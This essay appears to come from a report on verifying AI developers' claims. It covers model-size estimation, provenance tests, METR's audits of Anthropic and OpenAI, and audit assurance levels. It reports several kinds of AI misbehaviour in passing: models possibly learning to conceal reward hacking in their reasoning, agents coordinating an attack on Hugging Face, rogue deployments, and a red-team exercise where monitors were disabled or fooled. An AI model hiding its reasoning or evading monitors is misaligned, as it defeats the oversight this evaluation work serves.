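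Suppose a customer sees a model write 100 tokens a second. A server with eight H100 chips can read about 27 trillion bytes a second, or 270 billion bytes per token at that speed. At two bytes per parameter, the model can use at most about 135 billion parameters for each token. But the customer doesn't know which chips the provider uses or how much it compresses the weights. If the provider compresses them to one byte each, the limit is 270 billion, and chips with twice the memory speed would raise it to 540 billion.

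*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) replaces this crude ceiling with a model that also covers arithmetic, network delays and the ways a provider can divide work among chips and customers. It calculates the trade-off between speed and cost per token for a given language model. An outsider can then check which model sizes fit the advertised price, although that price also includes an unknown profit margin. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* gives the inputs for GPT-4o as 100 to 150 tokens a second and $10 per million tokens. Thompson quotes one of Erdil's estimates for an OpenAI model, about 200 billion parameters, which "could easily be off by a factor of 2", so the true figure could be anywhere from 100 to 400 billion.

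*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A model can't work out the year a little-known museum opened, so it has to store the answer, and each parameter holds only a few bits. Li put 1,400 such questions to 93 open models of known size and fitted a line relating size to the share of correct answers. When Li predicted each model's size from a line fitted to the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% interval for a new model extends about a factor of three in each direction. For the example model, even a perfect central estimate would give a range of roughly 23 to 210 billion parameters, which is less informative to a customer than the "50–100 billion" on the EU's form. The method underestimates the size of models that refuse many questions.

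The two methods measure different things in a mixture of experts. Speed depends mainly on the parameters used for each token, while Li found that knowledge tracks the total number of parameters more closely. A model that is very fast for how much it knows is therefore probably a mixture of experts. A looped model should be slow for how much it knows. If the example model ran its layers twice per token, it would have the speed of a 140-billion-parameter model and the knowledge of a 70-billion-parameter one. But that twofold gap is well within the error of either method, and the model's width would still be 8,192, so an outsider would have little chance of spotting the loop.

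Training compute is harder to estimate than size, because the usual formula also needs the number of training tokens. If the estimates of parameters and tokens could each be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of four. The example model's training compute could then be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the EU's strictest duties apply to it.

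### Testing descent by comparing weights

If the developer released the weights, anyone could compare them with Llama 3's to find out whether the model had started from it. Developers fill a new network with random numbers before training, so the hidden units in a layer (the small calculators that make it up) have no meaningful order. If two models were started separately, there is no reason for unit 17 in one to resemble unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves their order mostly intact.

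*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models were trained independently. For each layer, the test pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using each unit once, and checks whether paired units have the same position in the layer. If the models are independent, the pairing is effectively random, so on average only one unit per layer is paired with the unit in the same position. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, most units should be. The test converts each layer's agreement into a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close between independent models, and combines the results across layers.

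Researchers tested 21 models with the architecture of Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version for shared origin, comparing all 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values too small for the computer to represent, even though one of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The test also raised no false alarm on two models that the researchers had trained on the same data with the same architecture but from different random weights.

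Someone hiding a model's origin could renumber its units without changing what the model does. To catch this, Zhu and colleagues use two tables of weights in each layer that would have to be shuffled in the same way. They pair the two models' units once with each table and check whether the pairings agree. This version of the test has no mathematical guarantee for its p-values, but it behaved correctly on 141 pairs of independent models and still worked after the team retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also compare models of different sizes, and it identified the layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to initialize Llama 3.2 3B.

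Both versions count a distilled model as independent of its teacher if it started from fresh random weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) also classes distilled models as unrelated. In its weight test, three known descendants of Llama 2 scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336, while seven independent models scored below 0.00005. Tests like these could confirm that the example model doesn't descend from Llama 3, but not that its developer never trained it on Llama 3's answers. Methods for detecting distillation are newer. Li cites one that looks for signs of the teacher in how a student model distributes tokens among its experts, with a reported accuracy above 94%.

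The tokenizer, which holds the vocabulary and the rules for splitting text, is easier to compare but is weaker evidence. If the example model's 128,000 tokens all matched Llama 3's, the developer might have copied the weights, or might only have reused a good tokenizer, as many do. A developer who did copy the weights could also replace the tokenizer. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, avoid this problem by comparing only the tokens the two models share, such as "take" or "-tion". In related models, the lists of numbers that represent these tokens still line up once the same rotation or reordering is applied to all of them.

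### Testing descent with queries alone

The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) requires only each model's most likely next token. The tester sends random prompts to a suspect model, its possible parent and a group of unrelated models, and counts how often the suspect agrees with each. Suppose the example model agrees with Llama 3 on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of ten unrelated models on 430. The gap is about four standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance even after correcting for ten comparisons.

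Two models can agree often without one being copied from the other. Models trained on similar data agree more, so two independently built medical models might agree a great deal. The result therefore depends on choosing comparable unrelated models for comparison. Zhu and colleagues found raw output similarity unreliable. Code Llama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than did the predictions of the first Llama model, which was trained independently. Nikolić and colleagues do not consider developers who deliberately disguise a copy.

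The original developer can look for more distinctive evidence, such as traces of its own training data. Zhang and Goldstein mention a case in which a suspect model could read rare ancient Chinese inscriptions that the original team had included in its training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the training data, which a developer can keep secret. Models retain recent examples better, so a fine-tuned copy should still assign slightly higher probability, on average, to the last documents of the original run than to the first. If the developer shuffled the data, an independent model should not show this pattern.

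| Test | What the tester needs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hidden units (Zhu and colleagues) | Both models' weights | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 |
| Aligning token lists (Zhang and Goldstein) | Both models' weights | 100% accuracy on a public benchmark |
| Four older weight-based or internal tests, as Zhang and Goldstein measured them | Both models' weights | 81% to 99.6% accuracy; with 1% false alarms, they caught 37% to 99% of related pairs |
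| Next-token agreement (Nikolić and colleagues) | Queries | 90–95% of accusations correct; 80–90% of related pairs found |
| Memory of training order (*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*) | Queries that reveal probabilities, and the original training order | p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six of over 40 fine-tuned models |

Query tests are accurate enough to decide which models deserve a closer look, but with one accusation in ten or twenty wrong, they are too unreliable for a lawsuit. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, someone who screened 10,000 unrelated models on Hugging Face would wrongly accuse about 100 developers. Nikolić and colleagues used models of at most four billion parameters, so their error rates may not hold for larger ones.

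Similarity between two models also doesn't show which came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a way to work out which model descends from the other using the probabilities that models assign to given answers, but most leading companies no longer provide those probabilities.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture of experts with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) on GitHub, accusing Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen-2.5 14B. Developers can turn a smaller dense model into a mixture of experts by copying its layers into several experts and continuing the training.

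HonestAGI compared how widely the attention weights vary from layer to layer in the two models and found an average correlation of 0.927. The post also cited a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (zhangxinyue, 2025). Soon afterwards, a former employee claimed that Pangu had reused elements of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese news.

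Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had important innovations of its own, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also acknowledged referring to other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. The Decoder notes that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives.

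The copyright line fits Huawei's account at least as well as HonestAGI's. It is evidence that Huawei reused code, which open-source licences allow if the notice stays in place, but it doesn't show that Huawei copied weights. The correlation is more serious evidence, because HonestAGI's fingerprint was one of the better methods in Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark, where it was right 99.6% of the time. But the fingerprint reduces each layer to a few summary numbers and gives a similarity score instead of a p-value. A score of 0.927 means little unless we know how high unrelated models with similar designs can score. The accusation justified an investigation, but HonestAGI did not prove it.

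Since both companies had released their weights, a unit-by-unit comparison would be much stronger evidence either way. Zhu and colleagues ran one on Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. They found that it was not independent of Llama 2 70B, which Mistral's chief executive had already admitted.

### Whether query access is enough for an audit

None of these tests reveals much about what a developer rewarded. If an outsider compared the example model with an otherwise identical model whose graders never saw any reasoning, both would have a width of 8,192, about the same speed and no relation to Llama 3. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to give valid results whatever data a developer trained on, so its results don't show what the training was for. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) show how changes in log-probabilities can reveal that a provider has replaced a hidden prompt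 or fine-tuned a model. A customer could learn this way that the developer had retrained the model in June, but would have to ask the developer for the reason.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than queries even to judge how a model behaves. With the weights, auditors can calculate which inputs are most likely to make the model fail, examine its internal computations, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities that don't normally appear. With only prompts, they have to find the same failures largely by trial and error. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see code, documentation and the company's own test results, to help them decide what to test. Every audit should state what access the auditor had, they argue, so that readers don't mistake a clean result from a few thousand prompts for a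 thorough inspection.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access, but only as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries work on any architecture, carry less risk for the company than handing over weights, and test the actual system instead of a description of it. The paper also discusses when auditors need more access. They need it, for example, to test claims about training. A few dozen prompts might be enough to test a claim about behaviour, such as whether a hospital's fine-tuned copy of a model still refuses harmful requests.

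The paper goes too far in assuming that query results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. Some models can recognise a test, and a provider may not be serving the model it names. Li cites a check of 31 services offering Llama models, which found that 11 gave answers with a different distribution from those of Meta's own weights. Some of these providers may only have compressed the weights to save money, but their customers were still not using the weights Meta released.

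An auditor who has inspected a model's weights needs a way to confirm that the public gets the same model. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, suggest that the API return tokens in order of probability, without the probabilities. A model's width restricts the scores it can give to tokens, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible orders, and another model can almost never produce the same ones. After one training step, a small model could no longer produce any of the full rankings they tested. Constructing false weights that fit a model's rankings is computationally intractable in general, although nobody has ruled out faking the rankings themselves.

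A full ranking would let outsiders reconstruct W approximately, so the company should publish only the top of the list. The researchers needed the top 2,481 tokens to distinguish the 8-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model from its Instruct version, but even commercial APIs with higher limits return only 20.

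## Reviewing design claims with access inside the company

Outsiders can't query a model to find out what its developer rewarded in training, but the developer's engineers can look it up. A reviewer with access inside the company can question those engineers, read internal documents and report whether the company's public claims are accurate. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has done this at several leading companies. In these reviews, it mostly assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe. But companies often argue that a model is safe partly because of how they built it, for instance because they didn't train its reasoning to look innocent, so METR has had to ask about design as well.

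### METR's 2025 review at Anthropic

Anthropic argued in a 2025 report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and contribute to a later catastrophe. One of the report's three main arguments was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) describes METR's method in enough detail for another reviewer to copy it.

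On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft, along with the cuts it planned for the public version and the replacement text. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel, but at first could not discuss it with most of their own colleagues. Anthropic also shared its internal stress-testing team's draft critique, raw samples from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. It let METR talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about tests of an early checkpoint.

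METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of statements to confirm or deny with a short explanation. For the statements, METR chose assumptions that its own assessment would depend on. The table lists paraphrases of the statements about architecture and training, with the answers that the developer of the example model should give.

| Statement for the developer to confirm | Correct answer for the example model |
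|---|---|
| Nobody trained or modified the model in a way meant, or likely, to reduce a dangerous capability silently | Confirm |
| The model has no surprising feature that METR hasn't heard about and that would affect its dangerous abilities, such as learning while in use or notes shared between many copies | Confirm |
| The model doesn't do especially large amounts of computation between written tokens, and the developer has no particular reason to think it does enough there to reason about complex matters, such as whether it is being tested | Confirm; deny for the variant with 1,000 loops |
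| The chain of thought comes from pretraining and from RL on outcomes, and nobody optimised it directly to be legible or to win approval | Deny: in 2.4% of episodes, a check rewarded reasoning in a single language |
| The model received no negative reward directly on its chain of thought for reasoning about deception, cheating or other misaligned behaviour | Confirm: the check looked only at language |
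| No checkpoint deliberately did badly in tests or reasoned about doing so, and the developer ran monitoring that should have noticed | Confirm only if such monitoring ran throughout training |

METR's separate questions about making reasoning legible and about punishing bad thoughts are useful because the example model's developer did the first by accident but did not do the second. A single question about "training on the chain of thought" would not have distinguished them. The statement about computation between tokens is less precise. A developer whose model loops twice could honestly confirm it, because nobody has defined "especially large". Asking for the model's opaque serial depth would fix that.

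The checklist also includes a catch-all statement that the developer hasn't withheld anything else researchers would consider essential for judging the model's most dangerous abilities. This won't uncover mistakes the company doesn't know about, but it makes a deliberate omission a false statement.

METR published the statements but did not publish Anthropic's answers or say which statements Anthropic had confirmed. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5. In that case, according to METR's Lucas Sato, the redactions included some details and the specific wording of the checklist.

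### What the follow-up questions caught

After reading the answers, METR asked for more detail on five subjects: how Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitors, a "deceptive AI" persona seen in early versions of the model, the increase between models in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), training pressure on the chain of thought, and whether any employee had blown the whistle.

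Anthropic had said in the checklist that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report. Later, in the system card for another model, Haiku 4.5, it described how it had dealt with such pressures on three of its models.

The first answer looks like an honest mistake by people who had not checked. METR exposed it without reading any code, by asking "how much, and how do you know?", which prompted someone to look. But METR didn't inspect the graders, so the corrected answer also came from Anthropic. The correction evidently did not prevent the larger grading accidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

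The new answer weakened one of the report's arguments. Anthropic had reasoned that a deceptive Opus 4 would need a strategy for hiding its motives, and would have to devise it without writing any reasoning. METR replied that the model might not need a strategy, because RL could teach it not to write about misaligned goals, especially if training had discouraged such reasoning. METR therefore only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning, and suggested that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure of this kind in future. It still accepted that the overall risk was low, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable. A reviewer of a much stronger model couldn't rely on limited capability, so the same mistake in a checklist would matter more.

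METR was also unconvinced by Anthropic's evidence that training had not taught Opus 4 to conceal reward hacking. Anthropic had trained against the hacks it caught, and found that mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning declined at the same rate as hacks in its code. Anthropic argued that if the model were learning to hide its hacking, the mentions should have declined faster. METR thought this was far from obvious. If both fell by 80% in some model, that model might be hacking 80% less, or it might have learned to hide the hacks in its code and the mentions in its reasoning equally well.

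For some subjects, METR had only Anthropic's statements to rely on. It could not directly verify the effective-compute estimates. On whistleblowing, Anthropic stated that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy relating to sabotage.

### Interviewing employees

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to check whether they would independently give the same answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

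A single interview is very weak evidence about something that few people know. Suppose that 40 engineers worked on the example model's RL run and four of them knew about the language check. Interviewing one randomly chosen engineer would give a 10% chance of reaching someone who knew, and interviewing ten would give a 70% chance. The real odds could be better or worse, because volunteers aren't a random sample and an employee who knows about the fault may not think to mention it.

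As an easier check, METR asked Anthropic to let all its employees read the completed checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. This depends on employees feeling safe enough to object, and they may feel less safe since OpenAI dismissed its own technical contact for METR, for disputed reasons.

### Judging the redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what it planned to remove from the report. METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts fairly balanced secrecy against the public interest, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report.

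Most of the cuts to the public report concerned design: how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models and how one generation differs from the next. The rest concerned the state of its internal research. METR found that the cuts were relatively small, marked where they occurred, and justified, since competitors could plausibly have used the details. Only two mattered to METR's conclusions, the estimate of effective compute and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. METR recommended summarising them, and Anthropic added some details and a note that it had shared the compute estimate, which remains unpublished, with METR.

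The two organisations had a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, but it made no changes. By then both documents had gone through several drafts, and METR's objections had fallen from 17 minor and six significant ones to nine minor and three significant. Anthropic had dealt with many of them, which is a good reason to show a company a draft. But readers of the final review can't see what the report looked like before METR improved it.

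METR handled this better the following spring, when it examined a chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. It published both its original and updated reviews and advises readers to use the original. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing response as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release.

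### Four companies in early 2026

The 2025 review covered one company's report about particular models. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a broader review with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about the models' abilities and how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on what could be made public, and then wrote the joint report.

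METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust. The conclusion about robustness depends partly on whether people can monitor the agents' reasoning, so METR needed to know about the agents' design. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR found from the companies' information that none of their most capable models could carry out long chains of serial reasoning without writing them down. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

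METR had separate evidence for the first of these claims, from testing how well models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning. The second is harder to check, and the word "intentionally" limits it to deliberate acts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements could therefore be true despite the grading accidents they disclosed that spring. The developer of the example model could also have signed such a statement, because its safety committee had forbidden what the language check did. It would be better to ask whether any grader had received the reasoning for any purpose, and how the company had looked for such cases.

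The claim about architecture also covered only the models that existed in February and March. It did not cover GPT-6 Astra, a less monitorable model that OpenAI released in September, so a customer using Astra that autumn could not have relied on METR's finding.

A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. According to METR, the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which correspond to a model's chain of thought.

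METR acknowledges weaknesses in the exercise. Any company could leave without explanation until it approved the release of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public details about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Because METR wanted to stay on good terms with the companies, it was slow to push back on redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

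The right to withdraw quietly probably does the most damage. If one of the four companies had given alarming answers about its architecture and then withdrawn, the public would have read a report on three companies without suspecting that one was missing. Readers also can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

### Later reviews in 2026

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. Its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic had not yet disclosed the larger of the two grading errors in this model, and reviewers cannot learn of an error through checklists or interviews if nobody at the company has discovered it.

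In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI updated its answers to key claims from the spring questionnaire. Such updates are sensible because the old answers described older models. METR considered OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought reassuring, along with its internal monitoring and its willingness to share incidents. The comment about training is best understood as praise for a policy, because OpenAI had disclosed a month earlier that some training runs had accidentally violated it.

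METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed in August. In it, Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk examined how OpenAI's agents had coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through a shared message board. They focused more on what the agents did than on how OpenAI had trained them.

Anthropic then expanded access in October, when it began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

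For its largest published assessment so far, released on 5 November, METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees to find out how fast the company's models were improving and how much AI itself was contributing. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report METR's estimate that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain this, and its best guess was that AI's own help did. It had also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, which nobody outside the company could have discovered from the public version alone.

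On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Both findings are about the pace of research. With the same kind of access, METR could read the grader inputs from a training run, which would settle a claim like the example developer's far better than a questionnaire would.

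### How much assurance different levels of access provide

"Independent review" can mean anything from three weeks of queries to years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how far to trust a result. The last column below applies them to the claim that no grader saw the example model's chain of thought.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access that bears on design | What the auditor could establish |
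|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several checkpoints; chains of thought; the company's written statements about training | The company made the claim, and nothing obvious contradicts it |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs; compute records; records of decisions; interviews across several departments | The sampled grader inputs contain no reasoning |
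| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All weights and detailed logs; any relevant employee; internal messages about safety | No grader received the reasoning anywhere in the run, unless the company has faked its records with great skill |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering; checks on the hardware; surprise inspections by several separate teams | The same, even against a determined attempt to deceive |

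Brundage and colleagues stress that these costs are loose estimates. For the example model, whose pretraining cost nearly $9 million, a level 1 audit would add 3% to 7%, and a level 2 audit at least 11%. These amounts are large for a small developer but very small for the companies METR reviews.

At level 1, an auditor would probably have repeated the example developer's mistake, because the developer believed its own statement. At level 2, the auditor could read 200 grader inputs chosen at random from the whole run, and would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 2.4% that contained reasoning. The auditor must choose the samples, though, because the developer might innocently take them all from the final week, when the fault was already fixed.

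The two lower levels are good at catching errors but poor at catching fraud. This weakness matters less because the known grading faults at Anthropic and OpenAI were, as far as anyone knows, accidents. Level 2 would have been enough to catch most of them, but catching a fault as rare as the first one in Opus 4.6 would require scanning every grader input.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies and judged level 4 infeasible for now. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic seems close to level 2 in its duration and access, but only for the questions it covered. An auditor can reach level 2 on how fast a company is progressing while relying on the company's word about its graders, so a report should give a level for each claim rather than one for the whole audit.

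Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, thinks much talk of auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If experts can't yet agree on what the evidence means, a private verdict from a few of them is a poor substitute for publishing it. This is a strong argument about claims such as "the risk is very low", but it applies much less to claims about design. For example, two auditors who read the same logs should agree on whether a grader received the chain of thought, because that is a matter of fact.

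### Reading a report when some of the evidence is missing

Even after a good review, the public sees only part of the evidence. Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's grading accident describes three ways to deal with the rest. OpenAI claimed that the accident did no serious damage, but withheld the size of the training run and its reasons for thinking Redwood's power-seeking scenario was unlikely.

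A reader can assume that the missing facts support the company. Perhaps the run was too small for the slight pressure to matter, and staff had read enough transcripts to know that the model never mentioned such goals. In that case, OpenAI's claim looks very reasonable.

A more careful reader ignores the company's undefended claims and its staff's unexplained confidence, and relies only on the published evidence. That evidence makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out the power-seeking scenario. Redwood mostly took this approach.

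The reader can instead assume the worst, that OpenAI selected its evidence to persuade. Such a reader would wonder why OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and whether it ran other tests without reporting the results. Redwood has no evidence that OpenAI selected its evidence this way, but it considers the post "absolutely not convincing" under that assumption.

Ignoring undefended evidence is a sensible default, because the company then gets credit for everything it publishes but not for what it merely asserts. Assuming the worst makes sense when a mistake would have very serious consequences and the company has a lot to gain from a favourable answer. Most readers would find it exhausting to read everything that way.

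An inside reviewer can make it easier to decide whether to trust a company's claim. Had Redwood seen the size of OpenAI's run, it could have told readers whether the figure supported the claim without revealing the figure, and a suspicious reader would have had to distrust Redwood as well as OpenAI. But if the reviewer can't show its evidence either, readers have to take the reviewer's word instead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and a table in the report describes which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A reader who disregards evidence that the report doesn't defend will find little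 support for the details, and has to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

### Who controls the review

How far to trust METR depends partly on what the companies could do to its reports.

| METR review | The company's power over the text | What the company did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Review before publication | Made no changes |
| Four companies, February to March 2026 | Redact its own non-public information or leave silently; no right to approve the joint report | Some supporting details removed |
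| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve the whole post | METR changed no conclusions |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, 20 October 2026 | Veto or redact | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | Redact non-public information, with METR free to say so | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review was light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and had agreed to the work before the company announced its new terms. They expected later engagements to have different terms.

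A veto can matter even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who knows about it may write more gently. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential information. But METR also says OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A right to redact, with the redactions disclosed, is clearly better than a veto, because readers of the November report at least know that they are missing most of the best evidence, and roughly what kind.

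Companies have real reasons to want these powers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, while some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. The November redactions were meant to remove details that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable aim for a report about what makes AI research go faster. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so its secrets were worth a great deal. METR considers it very reasonable for a company to check that a report doesn't leak intellectual property, and thinks that informal arrangements let both sides try out methods without the friction of formal oversight. Stricter terms might have meant fewer reviews, since a company can refuse a voluntary one.

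Commercial sensitivity is also a convenient reason for withholding information, because it covers nearly everything about training. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators describe the model and settings they tested, the tools and computing budget, and their checks for cheating, all subject to security and confidentiality. The list doesn't include how the developer trained the model. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access to reasoning traces since GPT-5, which helps them judge whether a model is deceiving its testers. But they also need to know whether a grader shaped those traces, which they can't determine from the traces alone.

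METR's funding creates less of a conflict of interest than a commercial auditor's would. Donations fund it, and it accepts no payment from companies for its reviews, as Chan and Huamani report. Companies do give it access to models and free tokens, which METR also uses for its own research and engineering. Anthropic holds that an evaluator should own no equity in the company under review and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR clearly meets the equity condition. Whether it depends operationally on the companies is debatable, since it can't study their unreleased models without their permission, and it has admitted that the need for good relations influenced what it wrote.

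To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the industry. From level 3 upwards, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Standard contracts seem most urgent, because the terms in the table varied from one review to the next and readers have to look them up each time. A contract could also require each company to announce at the start that it is taking part, so that it couldn't withdraw unnoticed. This would not expose any trade secrets.

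None of the published terms sets a penalty for a false answer. When Anthropic's first answer about the chain of thought turned out to be wrong, the company corrected it and revised its report, and METR told the public what had happened. This good outcome depended on Anthropic's cooperation. A company can be fined for giving the EU's AI Office misleading information in reply to a formal request, but if it misleads METR, it mainly risks its reputation, and only if METR finds out and is allowed to publish the fact.

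A future contract could make the 2025 precedent a rule by requiring the developer to tell the reviewer within, say, a week of learning that an answer was wrong, and by allowing the reviewer to publish which statement had changed and when. For the example model, the reviewer would report that on 2 April the developer withdrew its confirmation that nobody had trained the chain of thought to be legible. A customer who relied on the model's reasoning would then know to ask for details.

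## Proving how a model was trained

An auditor who reads the example model's grader inputs still has to assume that those inputs come from the run that produced the released weights. A dishonest developer could train the model one way and hand over the records of a different run. Since 2021, researchers have been looking for ways to remove this assumption by letting a developer show that a particular file of weights came from particular code, data and settings. A sceptic should be able to check this without trusting anyone and, ideally, without seeing the company's secrets.

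A verifier can rerun parts of the training, the developer can supply a cryptographic proof, or the chips can produce a signed record of what they ran. These methods work on small models or single training steps, but nobody has yet shown one working on a full frontier training run that includes RL.

### Replaying parts of a run

Training is a long series of small updates to a model's weights. Anyone who has the weights at one point, the next batches of data, the code and suitable chips can compute the weights that should follow. A verifier can therefore rerun a few stretches of training, rather than the whole run, and check whether the resulting weights match those the developer reported.

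The developer first has to commit to a training history that it can't change later. It saves checkpoints at regular intervals and publishes hashes of the checkpoints, the code and the order of the data. To publish one hash instead of thousands, it can build a Merkle tree, in which the checkpoints' hashes are hashed together in pairs, and the results are paired and hashed again until only one hash, the root, is left. With 1,000 checkpoints, ten further hashes are enough to confirm that any one of them belongs under the root. The verifier then picks segments of the training run at random, reruns each from its starting checkpoint and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

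The segments to check have to be drawn after the developer's commitment, because otherwise the developer could train only those segments honestly. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking deep-learning experiments, takes its random numbers from something that doesn't yet exist when the developer commits, such as the next block of a blockchain.

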